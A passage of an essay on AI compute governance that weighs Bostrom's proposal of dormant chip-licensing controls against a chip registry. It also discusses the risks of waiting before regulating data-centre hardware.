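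Bostrom suggests building the means of control early and holding them in reserve. For AI, this might mean chips with a built-in licensing system that regulators leave switched off. That would deal with much of the timing problem, because redesigning chips and replacing old ones takes years. But Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could activate the controls for its own purposes. A registry is safer to have ready, because it records where the chips are but cannot be used to switch them off.

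Waiting has some merit. AI progress may slow down, or researchers may learn to control advanced systems, and governments would then have avoided a serious mistake. thedavidsj points out that many people have confidently predicted the end of the world before. This is a reason to be careful about measures that nobody could later undo, though it does not show that today's warnings are wrong.

Delay could nevertheless hurt the people who most dislike intrusive controls. For now, a government can make a large hidden training run much harder by tracking data centre chips, which very few households own. If it does nothing until home computers are powerful enough for such runs, it will have to either inspect those computers or give up on preventing the runs.
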